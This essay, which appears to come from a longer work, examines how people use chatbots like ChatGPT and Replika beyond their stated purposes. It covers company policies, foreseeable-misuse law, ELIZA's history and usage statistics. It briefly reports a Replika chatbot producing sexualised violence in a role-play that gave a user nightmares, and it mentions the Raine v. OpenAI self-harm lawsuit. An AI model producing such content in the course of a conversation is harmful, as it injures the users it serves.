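# How people use chatbots against their makers' stated purposes, and who answers for it

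## Stated purposes, actual uses and kinds of misuse

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and isn't offered for any single task. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known; others include Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). Companies tell the public what these programs are for, but people also use them in other ways. They confide in them, ask them for diagnoses, fall in love with them, or use them to make sexual pictures of people they know. Some companies also sell companion chatbots, which run on the same technology but are marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. When one of these uses causes harm, users, companies, courts and legislators disagree about who should answer for it. Much of the vocabulary for that disagreement predates chatbots and comes from the safety engineering of ordinary goods.

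### How a general-purpose chatbot works

Earlier AI systems usually did one job. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default, for example, trains a model to reproduce the known outcomes of old loans. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task comes first in such a system and the training data express it. Developers of a general-purpose model start instead with a very large body of text and no particular task. They hide words in the text and adjust the model until it fills the gaps well, a method called self-supervision because the text supplies both the question and the answer. In learning to do this for arbitrary sentences, the model builds an internal representation of how words relate to one another. It can use the same representation to draft a contract, find a fault in computer code or tell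 a child a story, though nobody trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Developers later tune the model towards answers that people rate as helpful, which makes it a better assistant but doesn't narrow the range of tasks it can do.

A user can give a chatbot a new use by typing a sentence, without having to modify the chatbot, buy an attachment or bypass a lock.

This breadth also makes the product hard to test. With the loan model, evaluators can hold back some of the old cases and count the errors, because they know what the model is supposed to do and what information it will receive. They don't know this for a chatbot, so they use benchmarks, standard sets of questions meant to measure general abilities. Wang and colleagues point out that these often bear little resemblance to what people do with the models. A company can release a chatbot with excellent scores and still know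 little about how it performs as, say, a bereavement counsellor.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, calls "general-purpose" a "greatly misleading marketing term". He argues that a language model will always produce some response to a prompt, but that it takes knowledge of the context to tell whether the response is useful. His low opinion of the responses is outdated, since models now do well at many tasks where he expected platitudes and fabrications. The rest of his argument still holds, because a chatbot answers just as fluently where it is unreliable, and the person asking is often badly placed to notice.

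### Where a company states the purpose

A company explains what its chatbot is for in several texts written for different readers. OpenAI is a convenient example because it publishes many of them.

Companies describe the purposes of their chatbots most broadly in marketing and public statements. OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists health, science, education, work and everyday life as areas in which the company wants people to benefit from AI. "Everyday life" could cover almost any activity. The company's mission statement is broader still and doesn't rule out any use of a particular product. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

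The mission statement also appears near the top of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), its contract with individual users. Users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. They should not rely on the chatbot's output "as a substitute for professional advice", and they use it at their "sole risk". OpenAI provides the service "as is", disclaims any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose and, as far as the law allows, limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months.

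A third text, the usage policy, defines the purpose by listing what people may not do. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Finally, published behaviour rules describe how the model should respond. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and has published versions since 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 version is based on faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

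These texts do not always agree. The March post suggests that ChatGPT is, among other things, for questions about health, while the terms suggest that nobody should use it in place of a doctor. Both can be true, as they are of a medical encyclopaedia, but the distinction is little help to someone who has no doctor to ask and will act on whatever answer appears. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) states that it prevails over the user's main agreement if the two conflict. The terms of use also state that they contain the entire agreement between OpenAI and the user, a standard way of keeping promises made elsewhere out of a contract.

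Another kind of mismatch is between the rules for users and the behaviour of the product. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, but it also wants its model to assume good intentions. In its example, the model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI acknowledges that the model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. A pupil who means to hand the essay in and a teacher preparing a lesson can make the same request for 1,500 words on *Hamlet*. Both will ordinarily get the essay, even though the pupil is breaking the rule against academic dishonesty.

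Sometimes the product departs even from OpenAI's own rules for the model. In March 2026 the company gave several reasons why its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. It usually writes the document up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour, so training has to catch up. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it cannot cover every situation that arises when very many people use a product. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure the gap. The company repeated this admission in nearly the same words when it published its October revision.

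The texts also change, sometimes several times a year, so whether a use was prohibited depends on the version in force at the time. In February 2021, according to the changelog of the usage policy, OpenAI barred developers from building tweet generators. Until November 2022, developers also had to register their applications with the company. OpenAI dropped that requirement in the same month it released ChatGPT, and said it would instead detect violations afterwards by automated and manual methods. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it revised the Model Spec's principles on how models should relate to teenagers, and the November usage policy clarified the protections for children and teens again.

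### Kinds of use and misuse

An ordinary dining chair is enough to separate four things that the word "misuse" tends to run together.

- Unplanned but harmless use: someone hangs a wet coat over the back of the chair. With a chatbot, someone has it play a bad-tempered innkeeper in a game with friends.
- Unplanned and risky use: someone stands on the chair to change a light bulb. Usually nothing happens. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until Monday is doing much the same.
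- Prohibited use: a café forbids customers to take its chairs to the beach, and a customer takes one. OpenAI's list of forbidden uses includes academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and political campaigning.
- Deliberate use to harm others: someone hits another person with the chair. The chatbot equivalents include writing threats, running a fraud and making intimate images of a real person without consent.

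A use can be harmless even though the company prohibits it, and some dangerous uses are allowed. Taking a café's chair to the beach endangers nobody, even if the café forbids it, and a campaign leaflet from ChatGPT may be no worse than one that a volunteer typed. Standing on the chair can break a neck, yet the café may have no rule against it. Deliberate harm to others is nearly always prohibited too, but it deserves its own category because there is a culprit other than the company and a victim who never agreed to any terms.

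Self-harm fits the scheme worst. OpenAI bars people from using its services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A person in despair who asks a chatbot about methods may well be breaking that rule, but is also the person it is meant to protect. The term "prohibited use" covers both this person and a fraudster. The same difficulty arises in the lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI, where the company argued that the user had misused the product.

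### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, where there is none, "generally understood patterns of usage". It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, the elderly and people with disabilities. ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from Serbia's standards institute, adds that such misuse may be intentional or unintentional.

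Suppliers decide a product's intended use, but they don't decide how people actually use it. Even if a chair is labelled "for sitting only", people will predictably stand on it, so a sensible designer makes the seat strong enough for a standing adult. ISO/IEC's general rule is that the design process should account for known human behaviour, even if suppliers feel that customers are using the product wrongly.

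American product law moved in the same direction. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, traces the change from an early California case, which limited a manufacturer's liability to products unsafe for their intended use, to an influential 1998 summary of the law, under which manufacturers can also be liable for foreseeable misuse. The misuse must be "reasonably" foreseeable, which one court said did not extend to "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". In practice the boundary is uneven. Courts have held it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a candle to scent it, and that a baby would drink furniture polish from a bright red container resembling a soft drink. They have held it unforeseeable that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. Courts have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that young people would rock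 a vending machine until it falls on them.

Marketing can make a misuse more foreseeable, for instance by showing people using a product unsafely, and so can repeated accidents. A manufacturer may learn little from the first accident, but each further one makes it harder to claim that nobody could have expected it. A company that was blameless when it sold the product may still be at fault for doing nothing afterwards.

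Chatbot makers can fairly argue that they could not list every use in advance, because people can ask a chatbot for anything. OpenAI observes in its usage policy that people use its systems "in new ways every day". This argument is persuasive for strange uses but much less so for common ones. It was easy to predict that lonely people would talk to a program that answers kindly, or that ill people would describe their symptoms to it. Unlike a furniture maker, a chatbot company can also study how people use its product, within whatever limits privacy sets, because the conversations pass through its own computers. Once it has done so, it can no longer claim that a use it found there is a surprise, even if it did not plan for it.

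### Three means of steering use

A company can influence how people use its chatbot through the way it trains the model, the product it builds around the model, and the rules it writes and enforces. OpenAI makes these distinctions when it says that the Model Spec "describes the model, not the entire product".

Training determines what the model tends to do with a request. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a few hard rules, which users cannot switch off, and many defaults, which they can. A hard rule should stop the model from helping someone make a bomb. Someone who asks for a comic insult should get one, although the model avoids abuse by default. Between these extremes, OpenAI leans towards letting users decide. In the October 2026 version, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).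 The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but the choice stays with the user. OpenAI therefore wants the model to go along with most unplanned uses, perhaps after a word of caution. Difficult cases matter most when a use is risky, but Mowshowitz, who thinks the document solid on the whole, complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and teach little about such cases.

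The product is everything else that the user meets, including age limits, settings and the memory that carries details from one conversation to the next. These features can change what a chatbot is good for even if the model stays the same. For example, a chatbot that remembers last week's quarrel makes a better confidant, whether or not the company intended that use. The product also includes monitoring. A company may run a classifier, a program that labels messages as medical, for example, or as showing suicidal intent, and may use the labels to decide when to display a helpline number or call in a human reviewer.

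People who breach OpenAI's usage policy can lose access, though they may appeal, and the company reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI's current ban on tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, applies to people who build or offer tools that give others such advice without a professional's involvement. It does not mention people who ask on their own behalf.

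ISO/IEC rank the corresponding measures for ordinary products. Safe design comes first because it is likely to keep working whatever the user does. Guards and protective devices come second because they can fail or be defeated. Information for users comes last because people may not follow it, and suppliers must not use it as a substitute for the other two. For a chatbot, training is the closest equivalent to safe design, filters and alerts resemble guards, and the usage policy resembles information for users. This comparison somewhat overstates the reliability of training, since rounding off a sharp corner removes the hazard, whereas a trained model behaves as intended only most of the time. It also slightly understates what a usage policy can do, because a company that can see a breach and close an account can enforce its rules. Unlike a chair maker, a chatbot company can also change its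 design for every user overnight, long after the sale.

### Four questions for each case

We can compare cases as different as a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist and a 2026 lawsuit over a death by asking the same questions about each.

1. What did the company say the product was for? The advertisement may give one answer and the contract another, and the date matters.
2. What did people do with it? Conversation logs show how common a use is, surveys show what people are willing to report, and court records show a few conversations in great detail.
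3. How did the company find out? It may have looked for itself, or it may have learned from complaints, journalists or a bereaved family's lawyers. The answer helps to fix the moment from which the use was foreseeable.
4. What did the company do, and what did it have to answer for? It may have retrained the model, changed the product or rewritten a rule, and it may have done so before anyone compelled it to or only afterwards.

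## ELIZA and the reasons people put programs to unplanned uses

The oldest case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program held conversations in English with people at typewriters connected to a shared computer. Weizenbaum named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because users could gradually improve its speech.

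ELIZA took its rules of conversation from a separate file called a script. By 1966, people had written scripts in English, Welsh and German, but the only serious ones made the program respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist. Such a therapist says little and encourages patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them. The best-known script was later called DOCTOR.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

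ELIZA scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords such as "I", "my" or "everybody". Each keyword had a rank, and the program tried the rules for the highest-ranked one in the sentence. A decomposition rule cut the sentence into pieces around the keyword, and a reassembly rule then joined some of the pieces to a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's simplest illustration is a rule that turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH".

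Suppose a nurse types, "I am tired of the night shift." The program finds "I am", keeps the rest and types, "How long have you been tired of the night shift". The nurse answers, "My manager always picks me." If "my" is the highest-ranked keyword, the program swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" and types, "Your manager always picks you". It also stores a second version, "Earlier you said your manager always picks you." When the nurse next types, "Nothing helps," which contains no keyword, the program can reply with the stored sentence. The nurse might well think that someone has been listening and has formed a view about the manager. With nothing stored, the program would have typed something like "Please go on". It has no information about nurses or managers, and it applies the same rule to whatever words follow "I am".

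Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know "almost nothing of the real world" without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and so supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

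### What Weizenbaum wanted it for

Weizenbaum had no customers and did not advertise ELIZA, so the best evidence of its purpose is what he wrote about it. The full title of his paper calls it a program for studying communication between people and machines. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) takes that title literally. He argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine types, and never meant to build a chatbot, a word that did not yet exist. The therapist was only an example of what the platform could run.

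Much in the paper supports him. Weizenbaum (1966) proposed experiments in which subjects would think a person in another room was typing the replies. Experimenters would make the program perform steadily worse to find the point at which subjects stopped believing this. They would tell other subjects from the start that they were talking to a machine, and study what these people came to believe about it. Weizenbaum thought the topic urgent because people increasingly based important decisions on computer output, and ELIZA had shown how easily a machine could seem to understand. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. Shrager also cites a draft from the MIT archives, signed by Weizenbaum, which opens with the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

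The claim that ELIZA was not meant as a chatbot at all goes a little too far. Weizenbaum introduced it as a program that makes conversation with a computer possible, and he spent most of the paper on how it processes text. He never ran the experiments, and Shrager presents his own reading as a hypothesis. On either reading, Weizenbaum did not build ELIZA to comfort anyone or to treat patients.

Psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital found ELIZA useful for research because it held one side of a conversation constant, and a group at MIT adapted it for teaching. But most people came to know the program through copies. Soon after the paper appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby consulting company, wrote an imitation based on the published description. It spread among universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing*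 printed another version, a couple of pages long, which owners of the first home computers could type in. Both copies reproduced the therapist, and Weizenbaum had warned in 1966 that this example might overshadow the idea behind it. His original code was missing until researchers found it in 2021.

A Danish version of ELIZA from the 1980s shows how a program can lose its original purpose. Its seller, Knud Fjeldsted, enclosed Weizenbaum's paper and quoted Weizenbaum's later criticisms in the manual, but then told buyers to forget all that for a while, have some entertaining conversations and talk to the program as they would to a psychiatrist. He also built the therapist's script into the program so that users could not edit it, which removed the feature that had made ELIZA a research platform.

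### Confidences and psychiatrists

The best-known story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum reported that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and then asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He retold the story in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage reproduced in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). In the book, he added that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program, and that even a short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

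According to the same book, Weizenbaum once suggested setting up the system so that he could examine everyone's conversations with ELIZA, and people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He learned from their protest what they had been using the program for. Chatbot companies still face this problem, because they can find out about private uses only by examining conversations that users thought were private.

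The evidence is anecdotal and comes from one man who had become a critic of his own field. Nobody counted how many people confided in ELIZA or recorded what the secretary typed, and she may simply have disliked being watched. The Eliza Archaeology project has searched the staff lists but has not identified her. It has also found earlier drafts of the famous sample conversation, in which a young woman tells the program about her boyfriend and her father. They differ from the published version in ways that suggest Weizenbaum tidied it for print. "Delusional" is too strong a word for the secretary, who knew she was talking to a machine. Shrager argues, more convincingly, that people assumed ELIZA meant something and worked out what it was, as they do with the other party in every conversation.

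Weizenbaum explained ELIZA's workings in the 1966 paper because he believed that a program loses its magic once people understand the procedures behind it. The secretary knew that ELIZA was only a program, but that was not enough to dispel the magic for her. Her story is early, though slender, evidence that telling people what a chatbot is will not by itself change what they do with it.

The professionals alarmed Weizenbaum more. The first of three shocks he lists in his book, quoted in Asia Times, was that practising psychiatrists seriously believed DOCTOR could grow into a "nearly completely automatic form of psychotherapy". One of them was Kenneth Colby of Stanford, whose advice and support Weizenbaum had acknowledged in print in 1963. Colby, Watt and Gilbert presented their own program in *A computer method of psychotherapy* in February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper. They hoped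 such a program could help hospitals short of therapists, and estimated that one shared computer could handle several hundred patients an hour.

Weizenbaum replied that a helper has to take part in the other person's experience of a problem and come to understand it through empathy. In a passage that Fjeldsted reprinted, he wrote that he had not imagined any psychiatrist would want this "entirely supplanted by pure technique". Colby thought that herding thousands of patients into understaffed hospitals was already dehumanising, and that computers might make their treatment more humane.

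Weizenbaum allowed that computers might sometimes reach correct psychiatric judgements, but only on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*). Colby thought the program should be compared with the care patients were actually getting. Good trial results would have helped Colby's case without answering Weizenbaum's objection. Weizenbaum's position is hard to maintain for someone who has no therapist, but he was right that a shortage of treatment can lead people to accept a program as treatment before anyone has shown that it helps.

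### Why unplanned uses arise

Part of the explanation applies to all technology. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argued in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992) that designers imagine a user with particular skills, motives and surroundings, and build those assumptions into the object. She called the result a script, by analogy with a film script. In one of her examples, the designers of a solar lighting kit for rural Africa used non-standard plugs and fixed-length cables to stop people from damaging it. The cables did not suit every house, and local electricians could not adapt the kit because ordinary parts did not fit. The designers had imagined a householder who would leave the kit alone. Similarly, Weizenbaum had in mind an experimental subject or a curious colleague, but his secretary wanted to talk to ELIZA in private.

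A designer cannot close this gap just by thinking harder about users. Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, argued in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) that knowledge of a need is often "sticky", meaning that it is hard to pass on to the company that could act on it. Users who cannot wait for the company to act modify the product themselves. In the 1970s, cyclists in California who wanted to ride down mountains built their own bicycles from strong old frames, fat tyres and motorcycle brakes, years before large manufacturers sold any.

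Von Hippel's account is mostly positive and fits chatbots only in part. The cyclists needed tools and skill, which kept their numbers small, and they could tell when a frame had cracked. Chatbot users need no tools or skill, but they may never discover that the advice they got was bad.

Some products are also more open to adaptation than others. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, called systems "generative" if they let a wide range of people produce changes that nobody anticipated. The personal computer was generative because it ran any program that anyone wrote for it, whereas a dedicated word processor did only what its maker had chosen. The same openness let in viruses and spam, and Zittrain expected frightened users and makers to retreat to "tethered appliances", which the manufacturer could watch and alter from a distance. A chatbot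 is as open to new uses as a personal computer, but it stays tethered to the company's machines.

Several features of chatbots strengthen these general tendencies. Most software restricts requests through its interface. A banking app, for example, has a button for paying a bill but none for discussing a divorce. A chatbot has an empty text box, so users can't see from the interface what the product does well or badly. Trying a request takes a few seconds and is often free, so the user loses almost nothing if the answer is useless and will probably ask again if it is good. In this way, a person who came for help with a spreadsheet can gradually end up discussing their marriage without deciding to use the program for that.

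The program also answers like a person. Psychologists have long found that people apply social habits, such as politeness, to computers they know are machines. ELIZA produced this effect by rearranging the user's words, but a current chatbot can respond to the substance of what someone tells it, so the user has to imagine much less.

Shortages of human help make some unplanned uses much more common than others. People seldom ask a chatbot to do what a friend, doctor or teacher would readily do for them at that moment. They turn to it at night, when they cannot afford an appointment, or when they are too ashamed to ask anyone they know. So unplanned uses tend to cluster around illness, loneliness and distress, where mistakes do the most damage.

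Finally, a company can grow through almost any use of its product. A subscription brings in the same money whether the subscriber drafts invoices or talks about a dead parent, and both people count equally in the total of weekly users. A company has reasons to discourage some uses, since very heavy users cost more to serve and a scandal is expensive, but it has little commercial reason to turn away a customer whose unplanned use seems harmless. This incentive helps to explain why a company may tolerate such a use for a long time, but it doesn't prove that any manager decided to encourage it.

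Unplanned uses matter more when a program has many users. If one person in a thousand tries some unusual use, probably no one will try it in a program with a hundred users, but 100,000 people will in a program with a hundred million. ChatGPT reached a hundred million users within two months of its release.

### ChatGPT and Replika compared

If this account is right, people should come to use a chatbot for what they need, even when that differs from its stated purpose. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test by comparing heavy users of ChatGPT, which it describes as marketed for productivity, with heavy users of Replika, a chatbot launched in 2017 and marketed as a companion. Participants had to have used one of the two for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers recruited them through the survey platform Prolific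 and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord, and kept 204 responses, 101 from ChatGPT users and 103 from Replika users. They then interviewed 15 people from each group for 45 to 90 minutes each.

Survey participants ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play for them by importance. The table shows the average ranks for seven, with lower numbers meaning greater importance.

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
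|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2.79 | 6.97 |
| Tool | 2.97 | 9.22 |
| Advisor | 4.10 | 6.41 |
| Tutor | 4.68 | 8.18 |
| Therapist | 8.87 | 6.88 |
| Friend | 9.79 | 3.98 |
| Partner | 14.27 | 6.97 |

Most users saw their chatbot the way it was marketed. ChatGPT users saw it above all as an assistant and a tool, and they ranked "friend" eleventh of the 16 roles, while Replika users ranked it first. The rankings overlap mainly in the middle. ChatGPT users ranked "advisor" third, and Replika users ranked it second. Replika users also ranked "assistant" level with "partner" on average, although they disagreed more about "partner".

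The interviews gave more evidence of drift. Thirteen of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a productivity tool or assistant, but about a third had also found emotional support in it. A 23-year-old man began to confide in it after he moved to a new city and felt isolated. A father first asked it general medical questions about his son's chronic illness and later confided in it as he coped. Among Replika users, 14 of 15 came mainly for companionship, but about half also used it for practical tasks such as writing or language practice. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

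Some ChatGPT users turned to their program for comfort, and some Replika users asked theirs for help with writing. An empty text box that takes almost no effort to try explains both, while loneliness explains only the first. The interviews also support the point about scarce human help. One man said that no person would put up with his asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day, and a manager asked ChatGPT about things he was too embarrassed to admit at work that he didn't know. The study did not examine the companies' incentives, so it can't test that part of the account.

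The two groups were similar in anxiety, most personality traits and trust in their chatbots' performance. Replika users, however, reported more depression, had less education and lower incomes, and were older, with an average age of 39 against 32. They rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.4 among ChatGPT users, and 27 per cent of them believed that some AI was already sentient, against 9 per cent. Manoli and colleagues conclude that digital companionship arises more from basic human needs than from the chatbot's design. Their data cannot settle this, because people chose their own chatbot, and a difference between the groups might come from the product or from the kind of person it attracts. The ranking of roles also followed the branding closely.

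A sample of heavy users can't show how common emotional use is among all ChatGPT users. Researchers need conversation logs for that. A third of 15 interviewees is five people, all of whom had volunteered to talk. The sample also leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot as a confidant, disliked it and stopped. All the interviewed Replika users reported benefits to their mental health, but people who had felt worse and deleted the app could not take part. Some participants still reported harm. One woman had nightmares after her Replika produced sexualised violence in a role-play, and another said that she had come to rely on ChatGPT for "every little thing". The researchers questioned each person at one point in time and had no comparison group, so they could not measure whether the chatbots made people better or worse off.

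### Uses that companies invite

"Unplanned" can be too kind a word, because companies design their products to attract some of the uses that they later describe as surprising. This is plainly true of friendship and romance with Replika. Users give the chatbot a name and an appearance, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, talk to it in voice calls and rely on it to remember past conversations. Manoli and colleagues say that these features "actively promote intimacy". People who fall in love with a Replika are using it as its maker intended, and the company had advertised the erotic role-play that it removed in 2023. Replika's unplanned uses are the practical ones, such as help with writing.

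The case against ChatGPT is less direct. In 2022, OpenAI chose to offer its language model to the public in the form of a conversation. *The Limits of Computation* notes that the company has never fully explained why. This form encourages conversational uses, and memory and a warm tone encourage them further. But these features also serve the product's ordinary purposes. People find it easier to correct a misunderstanding in conversation than to reword a command, and a program that remembers a user's job writes better letters. OpenAI has also warned users against emotional reliance. A friendly manner is therefore poor evidence that a company wanted people to treat its product as a friend. Better evidence would be advertisements that show people using it that way, or internal records of managers deciding to encourage that use.

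ELIZA fits the objection well. Weizenbaum chose the role of therapist, and he wrote that the program worked best if people were told at the outset to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. He chose the role for a technical reason, to hide the program's lack of knowledge, and was startled when people confided in it. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum had very likely seen this happen before his 1966 paper appeared, because he wrote in it that few programs ever needed explaining away more.

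A use can be unplanned and still invited if the designer does not want it but has made choices that predictably encourage it. Calling such a use "unplanned" is fair at first, but less fair once the company knows about it and keeps or strengthens the features that attract people to it.

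## What people use ChatGPT for and how OpenAI found out

ELIZA's users objected when Weizenbaum proposed to examine their conversations. OpenAI already has its users' conversations with ChatGPT. It also learns from complaints, news reports and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. But most people never complain or press a button, so OpenAI can learn what nearly everyone does only from the stored conversations, known as logs. In June 2025 users added more than 2.6 billion messages to the logs every day, which is too many for staff to read, and few users would want staff to read them.

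OpenAI therefore has a language model sort the messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gave the fullest public account of the method. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published it as a working paper in September 2025. Six of the seven authors had posts at OpenAI, and the seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard.

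### Counting messages without reading them

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 on ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), and picked one message from each. A language model called Privacy Filter removed names and other identifying details, and then another, GPT-5-mini, assigned each message to a category. The researchers saw only the categories and the totals.

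GPT-5-mini also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because many messages are hard to understand alone. In one example from the paper, "10 more" makes sense only once the model sees that the user had asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. The model followed written instructions to classify each message. It used one set to decide whether a message was probably part of someone's paid work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a yes and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a no. Another set listed 24 topics, which the researchers grouped into seven. They adapted this list from a classifier that OpenAI's research teams already used, so the company had been sorting messages by topic before it published its findings.

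The researchers checked the model's labels against labels chosen by people. To avoid having anyone read private ChatGPT messages, they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot website had agreed to share. The check covered 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed with one another, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about the method.

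That is a reasonable test for a common category such as writing, but a poor one for a rare category. If 1.9 per cent of the 149 conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, there were only about three of them. Errors also matter more when a category is small. Suppose the true share is 1.9 per cent and the model wrongly adds one in every hundred of the other messages. The measured share would then be almost 2.9 per cent, about one and a half times the true share.

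The researchers left out several groups altogether:

- users who had given their age as under 18;
- users who had told OpenAI not to train its models on their messages;
- conversations that users had deleted;
- accounts that OpenAI had banned or that were no longer active;
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in;
- business, enterprise and education plans.

Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but they remove many of the conversations that matter most to a study of misuse. The sample leaves out deleted conversations, which may include those users were ashamed of, and the conversations of fraudsters whom OpenAI caught and banned. It also excludes minors who gave their real age, but counts those who claimed to be adults as adults.

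### Personal use overtakes work

Both work and personal use grew in the year to June 2025, but personal use grew much faster.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |

New users did not cause most of this shift. Chatterji and colleagues followed groups of people who had signed up at about the same time and found that each group's messages became less work-related over the months. This is consistent with people arriving with one task and gradually discovering others. Similarly, OpenAI later reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a running total of kinds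 of task tried can never go down.

Three broad topics made up about 77 per cent of conversations. The largest was practical guidance, meaning advice fitted to the user, such as a training plan or help with algebra. The others were writing and looking up information. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent, and games and role-play 0.4 per cent. OpenAI described self-expression as a "niche" activity in its summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

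Messages about relationships, feelings and personal reflections make up only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages, but that amounts to nearly 50 million a day. In July 2025 about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, and 1.9 per cent of that is 342 million. The estimate is rough, because it applies an average from the previous 13 months to one month's volume and assumes that the people left out of the sample behave like those in it.

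The paper gives only the share of messages that were of this kind, not the number of people who sent them. If each person sent ten a week, there were 34 million senders, or about 5 per cent of users. If each sent a hundred, there were 3.4 million, or half of one per cent. The larger group would consist mostly of people who occasionally ask for advice about a quarrel, and the smaller of people who confide in ChatGPT every day. A company worried about emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may harm someone's life, would want to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

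### OpenAI Signals

In February 2026 OpenAI turned the study into a regular publication called Signals. Each month's figures come from 100,000 messages that adults sent on consumer plans, sorted with the same written instructions. OpenAI adds a little random noise to the totals before publishing them, which limits how much anyone can learn from them about a single message. This technique is called differential privacy. With OpenAI's settings, adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about seven, apart from a tiny chance of failure. The guarantee covers each message separately, so it is weaker for a person who sends thousands.

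By September 2026, work-related messages had fallen to 32.2 per cent of the total, from 51.6 per cent in July 2024, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Practical advice was the most common use, at 28.1 per cent, while writing had dropped from 34 to 21 per cent, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that looking things up had become about as common as writing, at roughly one message in five.

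These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The NBER paper put work's share at 27 per cent in June 2025, lower than the Signals figure for more than a year later, although both series show that share falling. The direction is therefore better established than the level. The decline is also weaker evidence about office workers than it seems, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, the firm's programming tool. If an accountant moves her work to an enterprise subscription bought by her employer, her work messages drop out of the count, but requests for recipes on her personal account are still included.

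The choice of sample can reverse the result. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied nearly the same categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. They classified 61 per cent as work, compared with 37 per cent in the worldwide Signals figures they used. Australians may use ChatGPT for work more than others do, but WildChat users had also chosen a free website that recorded and published what they typed, which few people would use to discuss a marital crisis. Ma and colleagues also counted academic activity as work, so a student's essay could count as work in their study but not in the Signals figures.

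### Clio and Anthropic's count of emotional conversations

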